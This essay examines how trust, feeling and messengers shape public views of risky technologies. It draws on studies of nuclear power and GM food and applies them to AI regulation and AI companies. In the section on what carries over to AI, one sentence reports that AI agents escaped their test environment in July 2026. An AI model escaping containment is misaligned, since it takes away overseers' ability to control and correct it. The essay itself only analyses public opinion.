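Dangerous things tend to be useful, because societies seldom put up with things that are both dangerous and useless. But people tend to judge things they consider dangerous as less useful, as in Siegrist's Zürich study. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit*, linked this to whether people liked what they were rating. Those who liked it judged its risks low and its benefits high, and those who disliked it did the reverse.

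Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people consult a general good or bad feeling about a technology and derive both judgments from it. This shortcut, the affect heuristic, is quicker than weighing pros and cons, so people should rely on it more when they are in a hurry. Fifty-four Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and pesticides, and about half of them had only 5.2 seconds for each rating. The average correlation between an item's perceived risk and its perceived benefit was −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among the others. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means that students who thought an item riskier tended to think it less beneficial.)

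In another experiment, about 200 students in Oregon read a paragraph on each of three technologies. Each paragraph covered only the technology's risks or only its benefits. After one group read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the paragraph hadn't mentioned any benefits.

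The paragraphs changed the intended judgment in only half of all cases. When they did, the other judgment moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time and in the opposite direction 23% of the time. Some students may also have been reasoning rather than relying on a feeling. Someone rating how much nuclear power benefits society "as a whole" could sensibly subtract the harm from accidents, and would then rate the benefit higher after learning that accidents are rare.

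Trust may come from the same feeling that shapes judgments of risk and benefit. Siegrist attributed the link between perceived risk and perceived benefit to trust in the people who run a technology. But a student might judge nuclear power safe, useful and run by trustworthy people because she likes it, without any of these judgments causing the others.

A first opinion also affects what people make of later facts. James Druckman and Toby Bolsen (2011), in *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies*, ran experiments on carbon nanotubes, which few people had heard of, and on genetically modified food. Adding facts to an argument hardly made it more persuasive, and once people had formed a clear opinion, they interpreted new facts in its favor. A voter who has decided that AI is dangerous may therefore treat a neutral report as another warning, and think better of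 whoever wrote it.

The most direct evidence about messengers comes from Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003), *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*. They recorded what 1,405 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom already thought of genetic modification (GM) in food production. The consumers then read material about GM food attributed to an industry association, a consumer organization or a government body, and judged a modified beer or yogurt. Neither the information nor the source changed their attitudes much. Their trust in the source and their view of its motives both seemed to depend on what they already thought of GM food. This complicates the view that trust depends on perceived motives, because people may suspect a company's motives partly because they dislike its product.

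However, Frewer and colleagues could not assign prior attitudes at random, so a general suspicion of large institutions might have made some consumers both dislike GM food and distrust the source.

### Two models of trust and risk

*Trust, perceived risk and attitudes toward food technologies* (Eiser, Miles and Frewer, 2002) helped to turn the disagreement into a choice between two models. In the causal chain model, trust in the people who manage a technology lowers its perceived risk, which makes people more willing to accept it. In the associationist model, a general attitude to the technology, which researchers measure by how acceptable people find it, produces both trust and perceived risk. The two are then correlated only because they have a common cause.

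The models imply different patterns of correlation. If trust works through perceived risk, then among people who think a technology equally risky, those with more trust should be no more accepting of it. If a general attitude produces both trust and perceived risk, then among people who are equally accepting, those with more trust should not think the technology any safer. Researchers can check this with a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two answers go together among people who give the same answer to a third question. For trust $T$ and acceptance $A$, at a constant level of perceived risk $R$, it is

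$$r_{TA \cdot R} = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TR}\, r_{RA}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{TR}^2)(1 - r_{RA}^2)}}$$

Suppose trust correlates with risk at −0.5, and risk correlates with acceptance at −0.6. The causal chain model predicts that trust and acceptance correlate at 0.3, the product of the two, and that this correlation falls to zero when risk is held constant. Holding acceptance constant would only weaken the correlation between trust and risk from −0.5 to about −0.42. The associationist model instead predicts that holding acceptance constant would eliminate the correlation between trust and risk.

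Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, compared the models on three sets of British data about GM food. They concluded that trust in regulators expresses, rather than determines, how acceptable people find the food. How good or bad people felt about GM food also accounted for much of the connection between trust, perceived risk, perceived benefit and acceptance. Boecker and Nocella, in *A critical account of the relationship between institutional trust, risk perception, and technology acceptance*, reached a similar conclusion from consumer surveys in Italy and Germany. They also objected to putting trust first in the causal chain, because trust only matters to someone who already sees a risk.

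*Restoring drinking water acceptance following a waterborne disease outbreak* compared the same models by the same method and found more support for the causal chain, as trust seemed to influence both perceived risk and acceptance. The results may differ because few people have strong feelings about tap water. When it makes their neighbors ill, they have to take somebody's word that it is safe again, so their opinion of that person can affect whether they accept it.

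### The same test on AI

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, a study based on a 2023 US survey, reports the correlations needed to run this test on AI. It did not measure general acceptance of AI, so support for slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems stands in for a lack of acceptance. The table shows how strongly trust in AI companies correlates with support for each policy and with perceived risk, before and after controlling for the third variable.

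| Policy | Trust and policy support | Same, at constant perceived risk | Trust and perceived risk | Same, at constant policy support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing AI development | −0.41 | −0.24 | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| Banning advanced AI | −0.26 | −0.01 | −0.39 | −0.30 |

For slowing AI, both links shrink by roughly half but neither disappears, so the two models do about equally well. For bans, the causal chain does much better, because people who trust the companies are no less likely to support a ban than others who see the same risk. Which model fits better therefore depends on the policy, even among the same respondents.

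Even the result on bans does not prove that trust comes first. Distrust of the companies may make AI seem dangerous and a ban attractive, or fear of AI may make people both distrust the companies and want a ban. The correlations would look the same either way. The second explanation is close to the fourth view, since the feeling about AI comes before the distrust. The results on GM food have the same weakness, because trust might have made people accept the food, and acceptance might then have made it seem safer. A partial correlation can count against one causal model but may still fit several others.

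Another finding in the US data fits the associationist model. People who trusted governments as a part of the AI system also tended to trust AI companies, with a correlation of 0.68. If voters were choosing between regulators and companies, we might expect those who trusted one more to trust the other less. A general warmth toward AI would explain the correlation, but so would a trusting temperament or a habit of picking high numbers.

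People with more trust in government were somewhat more likely to support slowdowns and bans, even after the researchers controlled for trust in companies, trust in AI, perceived risk and demographic factors. General warmth toward AI can't easily explain this, because it should make people less keen on restrictions. People who trusted the government more may have thought it could enforce such rules, since two of the three questions about trust in government were about its power to regulate. Perceived risk predicted support much more strongly than any kind of trust did.

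In a German survey from the same summer, people's hopes and fears about AI were closely connected. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analyzed telephone interviews with 1,506 people aged 14 and over using a Bayesian network, a statistical model that links answers that help to predict one another. Among those who strongly agreed that AI would make everyday life easier, an estimated 23% also strongly agreed that it might become uncontrollable, compared with 64% of those who strongly disagreed that it would make life easier. An AI system could be both convenient and uncontrollable, but the affect heuristic would lead people who expect the benefit to worry less about the risk.

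Feelings about AI had much less to do with whether people wanted it regulated. About 90% thought there should be legal requirements for AI, and whether someone expected AI to make life easier barely predicted their answer. Even among people who thought the European Union's planned rules were too strict, 73% wanted some legal requirements. Most Germans who like AI evidently still want rules for it, though with support this high there was little disagreement to explain.

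The arrows in the network do not show which factor came first, although they look like causes. Cremaschi and colleagues ruled out some directions in advance, so that, for example, views on regulation could not affect voting intentions. The interviews took place over three days, so they cannot show how anyone's views changed. The survey also did not ask about trust, so it can show that hopes, fears and views on regulation are connected, but not whether they are related to whom people trust.

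### How firm opinions about AI are

One objection to the fourth view is that it applies only to people who already have an attitude to the subject. Europeans had been arguing about GM food for years when Frewer and colleagues questioned them, but most people have given little thought to AI policy. If people have no opinion for a source to confirm, the source's competence, motives or values could matter more.

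The German data partly support this. By the network's estimates, 77% of people had not heard of the EU's AI rules, but only about 8% answered "don't know" when asked what they thought of them. The interviewers may have described the rules first, but many respondents must still have been judging them on very little information. They seem to have relied on their fears about AI instead. Among people who strongly agreed that AI might become uncontrollable, 48% thought the rules were not strict enough, compared with 14% of those who somewhat disagreed.

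Brodeur and colleagues' experiment on AI and the environment suggests that such feelings can change. One short text shifted Americans' ratings substantially, whether it came from a scientist or the news, while the information that Frewer and colleagues provided about GM food hardly changed anything. So when opinions were weak, the message had a large effect, at least when nobody contradicted it, and its source made very little difference.

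If messengers matter most to people without firm views, trust should also be more closely linked to perceived risk among those who feel they know little. Siegrist and Cvetkovich reported this in 2000, from 90 students' ratings of 25 hazards. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated the study with 1,070 people and 33 hazards, and their results contradicted the earlier finding. Further analysis suggested that trust in authorities matters more when people feel they have too little personal control over a danger. Many people may well feel this way about AI, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in detail beforehand, so the result needs a new test.

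### An experiment that could separate the models

A better test would change people's feelings about AI without giving them information about whom to trust. Researchers could give some respondents a paragraph about AI's medical benefits that mentions no company, scientist or regulator, as Finucane and colleagues did with nuclear power. They would then ask everyone how much they trust AI executives and scientists who warn about AI. If feelings produce trust, the paragraph should raise trust in the executives and perhaps lower it in the scientists.

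Other respondents would read about something that bears on a company's honesty but not on AI, such as its voluntarily reporting an accounting error in its customers' favor. Under the causal chain model, this should make the company's AI seem less dangerous and reduce support for restricting it. A comparison group would read neither text. Both effects might be real, in which case their sizes would matter more than choosing between the models. Asking people a week earlier how sure they were of their views on AI would also show whether a change in trust has more effect on the undecided.

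An experiment like this would last minutes, so researchers would also need to question the same people repeatedly over months to see whether their trust or their feelings change first. Pauer and colleagues cite a study of this kind, in which trust in experts and decision-makers five months before the Fukushima nuclear accident predicted how people responded to the risk afterwards. That trust can't have been a reaction to the accident, but it may have reflected how people already felt about nuclear power. A study of AI would therefore have to measure both trust and feelings in every round, starting before the next widely reported incident.

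## Whether lost trust can be won back: nuclear power

Pollsters have asked Americans about nuclear power since the 1970s, before and after the accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in the Soviet Union (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011). Over that time, official experts lost much of the public's confidence, while support for nuclear power fell and then climbed back to record levels. AI has no comparable history yet, so nuclear power is a good case for studying whether messengers or events change people's minds, and whether distrust fades.

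### How official experts lost their monopoly

For years, Americans who wondered whether reactors were safe had little to rely on except the assurances of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). A 1954 law required the agency both to build up a private nuclear industry and to protect the public from it. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, Walker (2000), the official historian of the AEC's successor, concludes that the agency gave priority to its promotional and military work and gradually lost credibility as a result.

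In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling, which is supposed to flood a reactor's core with water if a pipe breaks and the normal coolant escapes. Their model core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90% of it escaped through the break. The model was too different from a real reactor to prove that emergency cooling would fail in one, but the Atomic Energy Commission feared that the news would help opponents of new plants. It tried to keep the results from the public and withheld information from the congressional committee that oversaw it, while it hurried out interim safety rules.

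After the tests became known, the AEC held public hearings, which ran from January 1972 to July 1973 and filled more than 22,000 pages. Ford and Kendall (1974), two of the critics, write that the hearing board consisted of AEC employees. AEC staff, reactor manufacturers, electricity companies and a coalition of 60 citizens' groups took part. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had formed in 1969 to protest against the misuse of technology, did the coalition's technical work. Citizens who could not assess a cooling system now had scientists of their own to do it. Some scientists in the AEC's laboratories shared the critics' doubts, which was telling because they had no obvious reason to help them.

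The hearings led to strict rules. Some designers made significant changes to their fuel, and one utility closed an older plant rather than upgrade it, according to *No Undue Risk*, a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's safety work. The AEC's reputation still suffered, because press reports alleged that it had harassed employees who wanted tougher standards.

An earlier concession had also failed to win over many critics. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at an AEC-funded laboratory, claimed that the radiation the AEC permitted from nuclear plants would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received that dose. Walker writes that being insiders gave them special credibility, although most radiation specialists thought they greatly overstated the danger. The AEC proposed cutting the permitted releases about a hundredfold,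 but many critics doubted that it would enforce the new limits.

By then some people distrusted experts because of who employed them. After a radiation expert from a national laboratory debated a critic of the AEC, a college student who heard the debate said the expert "sounds good but we can't believe him. He works for the government." Walker attributes some of this distrust to the Vietnam War, which had soured many Americans on government and science in general, so the AEC's conduct was not the only cause.

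Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That year the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, argued in a joint report that a large official study of the chances of a reactor accident seriously underestimated the hazards (Gruss, 1974, *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979.

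The best-known defection came in 1976, when Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh, engineers in General Electric's nuclear division, quit to campaign for a California ballot measure that would curb new reactors. Time's *The San Jose Three* reported that nobody doubted their sincerity, but some scientists suspected that the timing of their resignations was political. All three belonged to a foundation whose members, a former member said, had a fervor for changing the world. General Electric said the engineers had never raised broad concerns with management, which they disputed.

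Bridenbaugh had given up a well-paid job, a sacrifice that should have made him believable, but California voters rejected the measure by about two to one in June 1976. Good Morning America's *Mark 1 Nuclear Reactor Design Caused GE Scientist To Quit In Protest* (2011) returned to his story because the damaged plant at Fukushima had five reactors of the General Electric design he had come to distrust. Goldman hoped novices could use track records like this, but this one came far too late to help Californians in 1976.

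### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station, the operators misread the signs, and about half of one reactor's core melted. Very little radiation escaped. Experts had considered such an accident almost impossible, while critics had argued for years that nobody could make a nuclear plant foolproof. The accident showed the public that the critics were right on this point.

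The company that ran the Three Mile Island plant made things worse. According to *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a company spokesman said there was "absolutely no risk of a meltdown" shortly before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declared that one was possible. In poll after poll, majorities accused the company of hiding the danger.

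Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviews more than 40 polls from the months after the accident. In the Harris poll, supporters of building more plants led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by one point shortly after it. Their lead recovered to 19 points by August, vanished in the autumn, and stood at 12 points in January 1980. There was no new accident that autumn, but the drop followed the release of a presidential commission's report that put Three Mile Island back in the news. Opinion therefore seems to have responded to news about the accident as well as to the accident itself.

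People also interpreted the accident to suit the opinions they already had, as the fourth view predicts. Some were reassured because nobody was hurt and the emergency systems worked, while others thought only luck had prevented a catastrophe. The share who called nuclear plants "not so safe" rose just two percentage points between October 1978 and the week after the accident.

The effect of Chernobyl on American opinion is less clear. Gallup found that the share of Americans who wanted nuclear operations cut back until stricter rules were in place rose from 40% in 1976 to 66% after Three Mile Island, fell to 55% in 1980, and was 66% again just after Chernobyl. According to the American Physical Society's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, Chernobyl turned ambivalence into firm opposition. But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports that Eugene Rosa of Washington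 State University analyzed 26 years of polls and found that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, alongside the buildup of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect. Gallup's figures fit either account, since the rise after 1980 could have come before Chernobyl.

### Why reactors frighten people, and why bad news counts for more

The Three Mile Island accident apparently injured nobody, yet it alarmed people more than many accidents that kill. The psychologist Paul Slovic explained such reactions in *Perception of risk* (1987). He and his colleagues had asked people to rate hazards on qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary and how soon the harm appears. Two broad factors accounted for most of the pattern in their ratings. One was dread, which people feel toward hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and unfair in who bears the risk. The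 other was unfamiliarity, which is greatest for hazards that seem new or poorly understood, or whose harm takes years to show.

The Pump Handle (2013), a public health blog, summarizes Slovic's work and notes that nuclear power scores high on all the qualities that make up dread. In one of the studies, students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while risk experts put it twentieth. The experts' rankings mostly followed the number of deaths each caused in a year. Slovic did not think laypeople were simply mistaken, because even a small reactor accident may be a sign that nobody fully understands the technology, while a train crash teaches them little new.

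In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), Slovic proposed the "asymmetry principle", that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He gave 103 students 45 invented news items about the management of a nuclear plant near their homes, and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust. Bad news had much more effect than good news. The only good news that many students thought would greatly raise their trust was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had the legal power to shut the plant down. This fits Lupia and McCubbins's argument that a chance of being checked can make a speaker believable even when his motives don't.

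Part of the asymmetry is good reasoning. Suppose a careful operator has a serious accident in 1% of years and a careless one in 10%, and a neighbor thinks her operator is equally likely to be either. An accident is ten times as likely under the careless operator, so it should cut her confidence that hers is careful from 50% to 9%. A year without an accident is only 1.1 times as likely under the careful one (0.99 divided by 0.90). The number of quiet years $n$ that would restore her confidence to 50% is

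$$1.1^{\,n} = 10, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 1.1} \approx 24$$

So even someone with no bias could need 24 years to get over a single accident.

Slovic's students were predicting their reactions to imaginary news. Later studies show that reactions depend on what people already think. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, questioned 396 Britons about GM food. Bad news again had more effect, but they attributed part of this difference to people's existing beliefs about the food. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), which reports two surveys, found evidence that people's initial trust in the nuclear industry or the food supply matters as well as whether the news is good or bad. Good news may therefore do little to reassure someone who already distrusts an industry, which would help explain why the AEC's concessions achieved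 so little.

### Nuclear waste in Nevada and sheep in Cumbria

In 1987 Congress made Yucca Mountain in Nevada the only candidate site for burying the country's most radioactive waste, over strong local opposition. *Trust as a Determinant of Opposition to a High-Level Radioactive Waste Repository* (James Flynn and colleagues, 1992) analyzed a survey of Nevadans with a structural model, which estimated the strength of links the researchers proposed between answers. Residents who trusted the officials in charge thought the site less dangerous, and those who thought it less dangerous were less opposed to it. Expected economic benefits mattered much less.

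This is the causal chain model again, with the same weakness. Nevadans who hated the plan may have distrusted officials for proposing it. But some grounds for distrust predated the plan. The government had tested nuclear weapons in Nevada since the 1950s while assuring nearby residents that they were in no danger. In 1970 the AEC announced a permanent waste site in an abandoned salt mine at Lyons, Kansas, without thoroughly studying the geology. It had to give up the site two years later, when the objections of outside scientists proved right.

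The United States still has no permanent site for its nuclear waste. *US poll finds support for deep geologic disposal* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports a YouGov survey in which over 80% of Americans thought finding a permanent solution should be a priority, and many considered deep burial credible. Burial is easier to support when the question doesn't name a state where the waste would go.

The sociologist Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992) uses interviews with sheep farmers in the hills of Cumbria, in northwest England, to study a more personal loss of trust. In 1986 rain carried radioactive cesium from Chernobyl onto their pastures. Official scientists expected the contamination to pass quickly, and the government at first restricted sheep sales for three weeks. But the scientists had relied on evidence from clay soils, which bind cesium. In the peaty soil of the hills,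 plants kept absorbing it, and some farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

The farmers could not measure cesium, but they knew about sheep. One expert suggested feeding the animals straw, which the farmers knew hill sheep would not eat. To test a mineral that might absorb cesium, scientists fenced sheep into small plots. Farmers warned that animals used to roaming the open hills would waste away in pens and spoil the experiment, and the scientists later abandoned it. The scientists had also been confident that the restrictions would last only three weeks. Since they had been so sure and so wrong about things the farmers understood, the farmers had reason to doubt them about cesium too.

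Unlike Goldman's novice, who has no knowledge to judge the experts by, Wynne's farmers had some knowledge closely related to the question and used it sensibly. Eiser and White (2005), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, summarize decades of research as showing that people trust those who seem knowledgeable, similar to themselves and honest. The visiting scientists were outsiders who did not know hill farming, and their early confidence made them look less than candid. Wynne's interviews cannot show how common such judgments are, because few people live as close to the evidence as these farmers did.

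### Japan after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), took two months to acknowledge the meltdowns. Officials were slow to publish forecasts of where the radiation would drift, and some people fled into its path. In 2012 an independent commission of Japan's parliament called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The safety regulator had been part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, an arrangement much like the AEC's. Japan set up an independent regulator later that year.

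Opposition to restarting Japan's reactors lasted for over a decade. In February 2023, 51% of respondents to an *Asahi Shimbun* poll supported restarts, the newspaper's first majority since the Fukushima accident. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices over the previous year. TEPCO's reputation recovered more slowly. In a 2025 survey by Niigata prefecture, where TEPCO planned to restart the world's largest nuclear plant, nearly 70% of respondents said they were worried about the company running it. Evidently many people can accept nuclear power again without trusting the company whose plant had the accident.

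### Why support came back in the United States

Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that American support for nuclear energy fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016, then recovered to 61% in 2025. Pew Research Center found a rise from 43% in 2020 to about six in ten, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) puts support at 77%, equal to the record in a series that goes back to 1983. That figure is probably high, because Ann Bisconti's firm has long polled for the nuclear industry and everyone in her online sample had to take a side, but Gallup and Pew also found support rising.

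Better messengers do not explain the rise in support well. In Bisconti's survey, respondents rated safety experts at a nearby plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and university professors as the best sources on nuclear energy. They gave the lowest ratings to social media, antinuclear groups and state politicians whose views they generally share. Bisconti notes that these findings are consistent over time, so the ranking stayed about the same while support changed a great deal.

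Her tests of messages also gave mixed results. Eight statements that people rated highly raised strong support only from 30% to 33%. A year earlier, a single graph showing that nuclear plants run closer to full power than other clean sources had raised it from 29% to 44%. Bisconti credits the graph's data and question-and-answer format, and suspects that the safety messages in the later test reminded people of danger. The two tests differed in too many ways to tell whether she is right. Both also asked the same people twice within minutes, with no comparison group, so some respondents may have guessed what answer the pollster wanted.

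Fading memory is a more plausible explanation, at least among the young. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found that in March 2026, 50% of adults under 35 would favor a nuclear plant in their area, compared with 39% of those 55 and older, who were alive during Three Mile Island. But support has risen too fast since 2020 for generational turnover to explain it. Only about 8% of adults in 2025 were children in 2020. If they were 11 points more favorable than the people they replaced, overall support would rise by about one point.

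Older people may also have forgotten, but forgetting did not help in the 1990s. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* reported in 1999, twenty years after Three Mile Island, that an Associated Press poll had found 45% support, ten points lower than in 1989. Sixty percent of respondents thought plants had become safer. Quiet years and a belief that plants were safer were evidently not enough to win back support.

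The need for energy best fits the timing of changes in support. Support in Gallup's series fell while energy was cheap in the mid-2010s and rose as electricity demand and prices did. Bisconti found that 44% of people who called energy a very serious problem strongly favored nuclear power, compared with 20% of everyone else. In ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026), a survey by a climate organization, 81% said that nuclear energy alongside wind and solar was important for affordable electricity, though the question mentioned affordability. Climate seems to matter less than cost. Only 44% of Bisconti's respondents associated nuclear energy "a lot" with clean air.

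There is also some evidence against this explanation. Gallup found no significant increase in Americans' energy concerns after the 2026 Iran war began, yet a record 46% in the March poll wanted more emphasis on nuclear energy. Concern may have risen earlier, or people may now think of nuclear power as a normal part of the energy mix.

It is hard to say how much trust recovered along with support. ecoAmerica reports that worries about health, safety and waste have generally eased since 2018. That could be a cause of the new support, but the affect heuristic would also lead people who have come to want nuclear power to think it safer. Gallup (2026) found that 53% of respondents still opposed a plant in their area in March 2026, down from 63% in 2001.

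### What carries over to AI

The AEC's history is a warning to any government that asks one agency to both promote and police AI. The responses of Slovic's students also suggest that AI companies would gain more trust by giving an outside body the power to stop a release than by finding a more likable spokesperson.

The essay on warning shots (accidents serious enough to alarm people without being catastrophic) predicts that an AI accident would move opinion as quickly as Three Mile Island did. It notes that earlier reactor accidents had attracted little attention, though some killed people. By 1979, however, the press was already worried about nuclear safety, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened less than two weeks before the accident. The essay acknowledges that a single case is weak evidence. The Harris figures also show that such a shift can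 shrink by half within months, so anyone hoping to pass a law would have to act quickly.

The Three Mile Island accident also happened at a place people could see. Reporters could stand outside the plant, families could decide whether to leave, and almost everyone in the country heard about the accident, though many were confused about what had gone wrong. When AI agents escaped their test environment in July 2026, there was no such place to see, and harm from AI may be spread thinly over millions of users who never learn of one another. Data centers are the exception, because people live near them. Seven in ten Americans would oppose an AI data center in their area, and 48% would strongly oppose it, which makes it less welcome than a nuclear plant. That opposition may have more to do with power and water bills than with what AI systems might do.

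Few people have ever visited a nuclear reactor, while many use a chatbot every week. Regular use should make AI more familiar, and perhaps less frightening, without teaching users anything about the dangers that Hinton warns of.

A good record may also count for less with AI. The neighbor in the example regains her confidence after 24 quiet years only if the plant stays much the same. In the 1960s utilities ordered reactors of up to about 1,100 megawatts when experience was limited to units of 200 megawatts or less. Walker notes that the small reactors' reassuring record was of limited use in judging the large ones. AI companies release new and more capable models every few months, so years without a disaster would mostly be evidence about systems no longer in use.

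## Whether campaigners can outweigh scientists: genetically modified food

GM food lost public support in Britain even though there had been no accident like Three Mile Island and most scientists thought it safe. The American Association for the Advancement of Science concluded in 2012 that GM ingredients are no riskier to eat than those from conventionally bred crops, and noted that the World Health Organization and the US National Academy of Sciences agreed. *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott et al., 2016) cites a survey in which 88% of the association's members but only 37% of the American public thought GM food safe to eat. No other subject in the survey, including climate change and evolution, had a wider gap. GM food is therefore a good test of whether people follow scientific agreement when groups they trust oppose it.

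### How Britain turned against GM food

The British government had lost much of its credibility over beef. During an epidemic of mad cow disease, ministers insisted for years that British beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister offered his young daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras. In March 1996 the government admitted that the disease had probably spread to people, in whom it was fatal. According to *Bioengineering microbial communities*, a review article, observers widely blame controversies like this one for low confidence in scientific experts and institutions.

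The first GM products caused little fuss. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, a course on science and the public, describes how a GM tomato paste and a GM cheese went on sale in the mid-1990s. Concern grew after North American soya arrived in Europe with GM and conventional beans mixed together, which made GM soya hard to avoid.

In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at a research institute in Aberdeen, said on television that GM potatoes had stunted rats' growth and weakened their immune systems. His institute suspended him, and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, later judged the study flawed. People who judged the two sides by their motives had some reason to trust Pusztai, because he had lost his position by speaking out. Supermarkets soon began removing GM ingredients from their own products. Peter Riley of the campaign group Friends of the Earth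 told The Independent in 2003 that customers had forced them to.

The polls suggest that Pusztai had less influence than this sequence implies. Ipsos' *GM Food* gives the results of five British surveys:

| | Dec 1996 | June 1998 | Feb 2003 | June 2003 | July–Sept 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support GM food | 31% | 22% | 14% | 14% | 13% |
| Neither | 16% | 15% | 25% | 33% | 39% |
| Oppose | 50% | 58% | 56% | 46% | 36% |

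Half of Britons were against GM food in 1996, and opposition had reached 58% two months before Pusztai spoke. The pollsters changed the wording after 1998, so small differences between the earlier and later surveys mean little. But the fall in opposition during 2003 is too large to dismiss, and the people who stopped opposing GM food moved to the middle rather than becoming supporters.

James and Marks (2006) used European surveys from 1996, 1999 and 2002 to track British trust in those who manage the risks of biotechnology. Trust fell between the first two surveys, as Slovic's asymmetry principle predicts, but rebounded sharply by the third, whereas the principle implies a slow recovery. Support for GM food was still much lower in early 2003 than in 1998, so regaining trust was evidently not enough to restore support.

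### Who took part in GM Nation?

In the summer of 2003 the UK government held a national debate, "GM Nation?", before deciding whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a form. *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, a page on the website of GMWatch, which campaigns against GM food, reposts press reports of the results. Of the 36,557 people who returned forms, 54% said they never wanted GM crops grown in the UK, and 2% said they would accept them in any circumstances.

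Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, compared the forms with a representative survey of 1,363 people interviewed shortly after the debate. In that survey, the last in the table, 36% opposed GM food and 39% took neither side. The forms underrepresented people with mixed feelings. A parliamentary committee reached a similar conclusion in *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003). It blamed the government for a tight deadline and a small budget that kept the debate from reaching beyond people who already held views.

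The organizers had also set up ten discussion groups of people with no significant involvement in the issue. Each group met at the beginning and end of the debate, about two weeks apart. The members did not want GM crops grown soon either, but they favored delay over a permanent ban. As they learned more, they became more convinced of the medical benefits and more worried about the risks, especially the long-term effects on health. Ten groups are too few to represent a country, but their reaction is a reason to doubt that informing people would have been enough to bring them around to the scientists' view.

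### The trust gap

Supporters of GM crops often blamed opposition on ignorance of science. Priest, Bonfadelli and Rusanen (2003), in *The "trust gap" hypothesis*, tested this with a 1999 survey of European countries and a 2000 telephone survey of Americans. Knowledge, education and trust in any single institution were only weakly related to whether people wanted to encourage biotechnology. The difference in trust between pairs of institutions did better, predicting how much countries encouraged several of the medical and agricultural uses in the surveys. Priest and colleagues call this difference the trust gap, and think it matters because audiences are choosing between competing claims.

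A small calculation shows why the difference could matter more than the level. Suppose scientists say that a food is safe and campaigners say that it is dangerous. Let $s$ be the chance, in a listener's eyes, that the scientists are right about such things, and $c$ the chance that the campaigners are. If the two make their mistakes independently, hearing both should multiply the listener's odds that the food is dangerous by

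$$\frac{c/(1-c)}{s/(1-s)}$$

Suppose people in one country put $s$ at 80% and $c$ at 85%. The multiplier is 5.67 divided by 4, or about 1.4, so someone who started at a 50% chance of danger should end up at 59%. In a second imaginary country, $s$ is 70% and $c$ is 55%. The multiplier is about 0.52, and the same person should end up at 34%. People in the second country trust scientists less than people in the first do, but they also worry less about the food because they trust campaigners even less than scientists.

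In Britain in 2002, whether the public trusted scientists more than campaigners on GM food depended on which scientists were speaking. Ipsos' *Trust In The Government Low* reports that 67% of people trusted university scientists to tell the truth about GM food, 63% trusted scientists working for environmental groups and 37% trusted government scientists. The four-point gap between university scientists and the environmental groups' scientists could be chance in a sample of about 300, but government scientists trailed the environmental groups' scientists by 26 points. Consumer organizations scored 70%, according to MrWeb's *Trust in the Government Low in UK* (2003). Because campaigners had their own scientists, whom the public trusted about as much as university scientists, many Britons may never have seen the dispute as one between campaigners and science.

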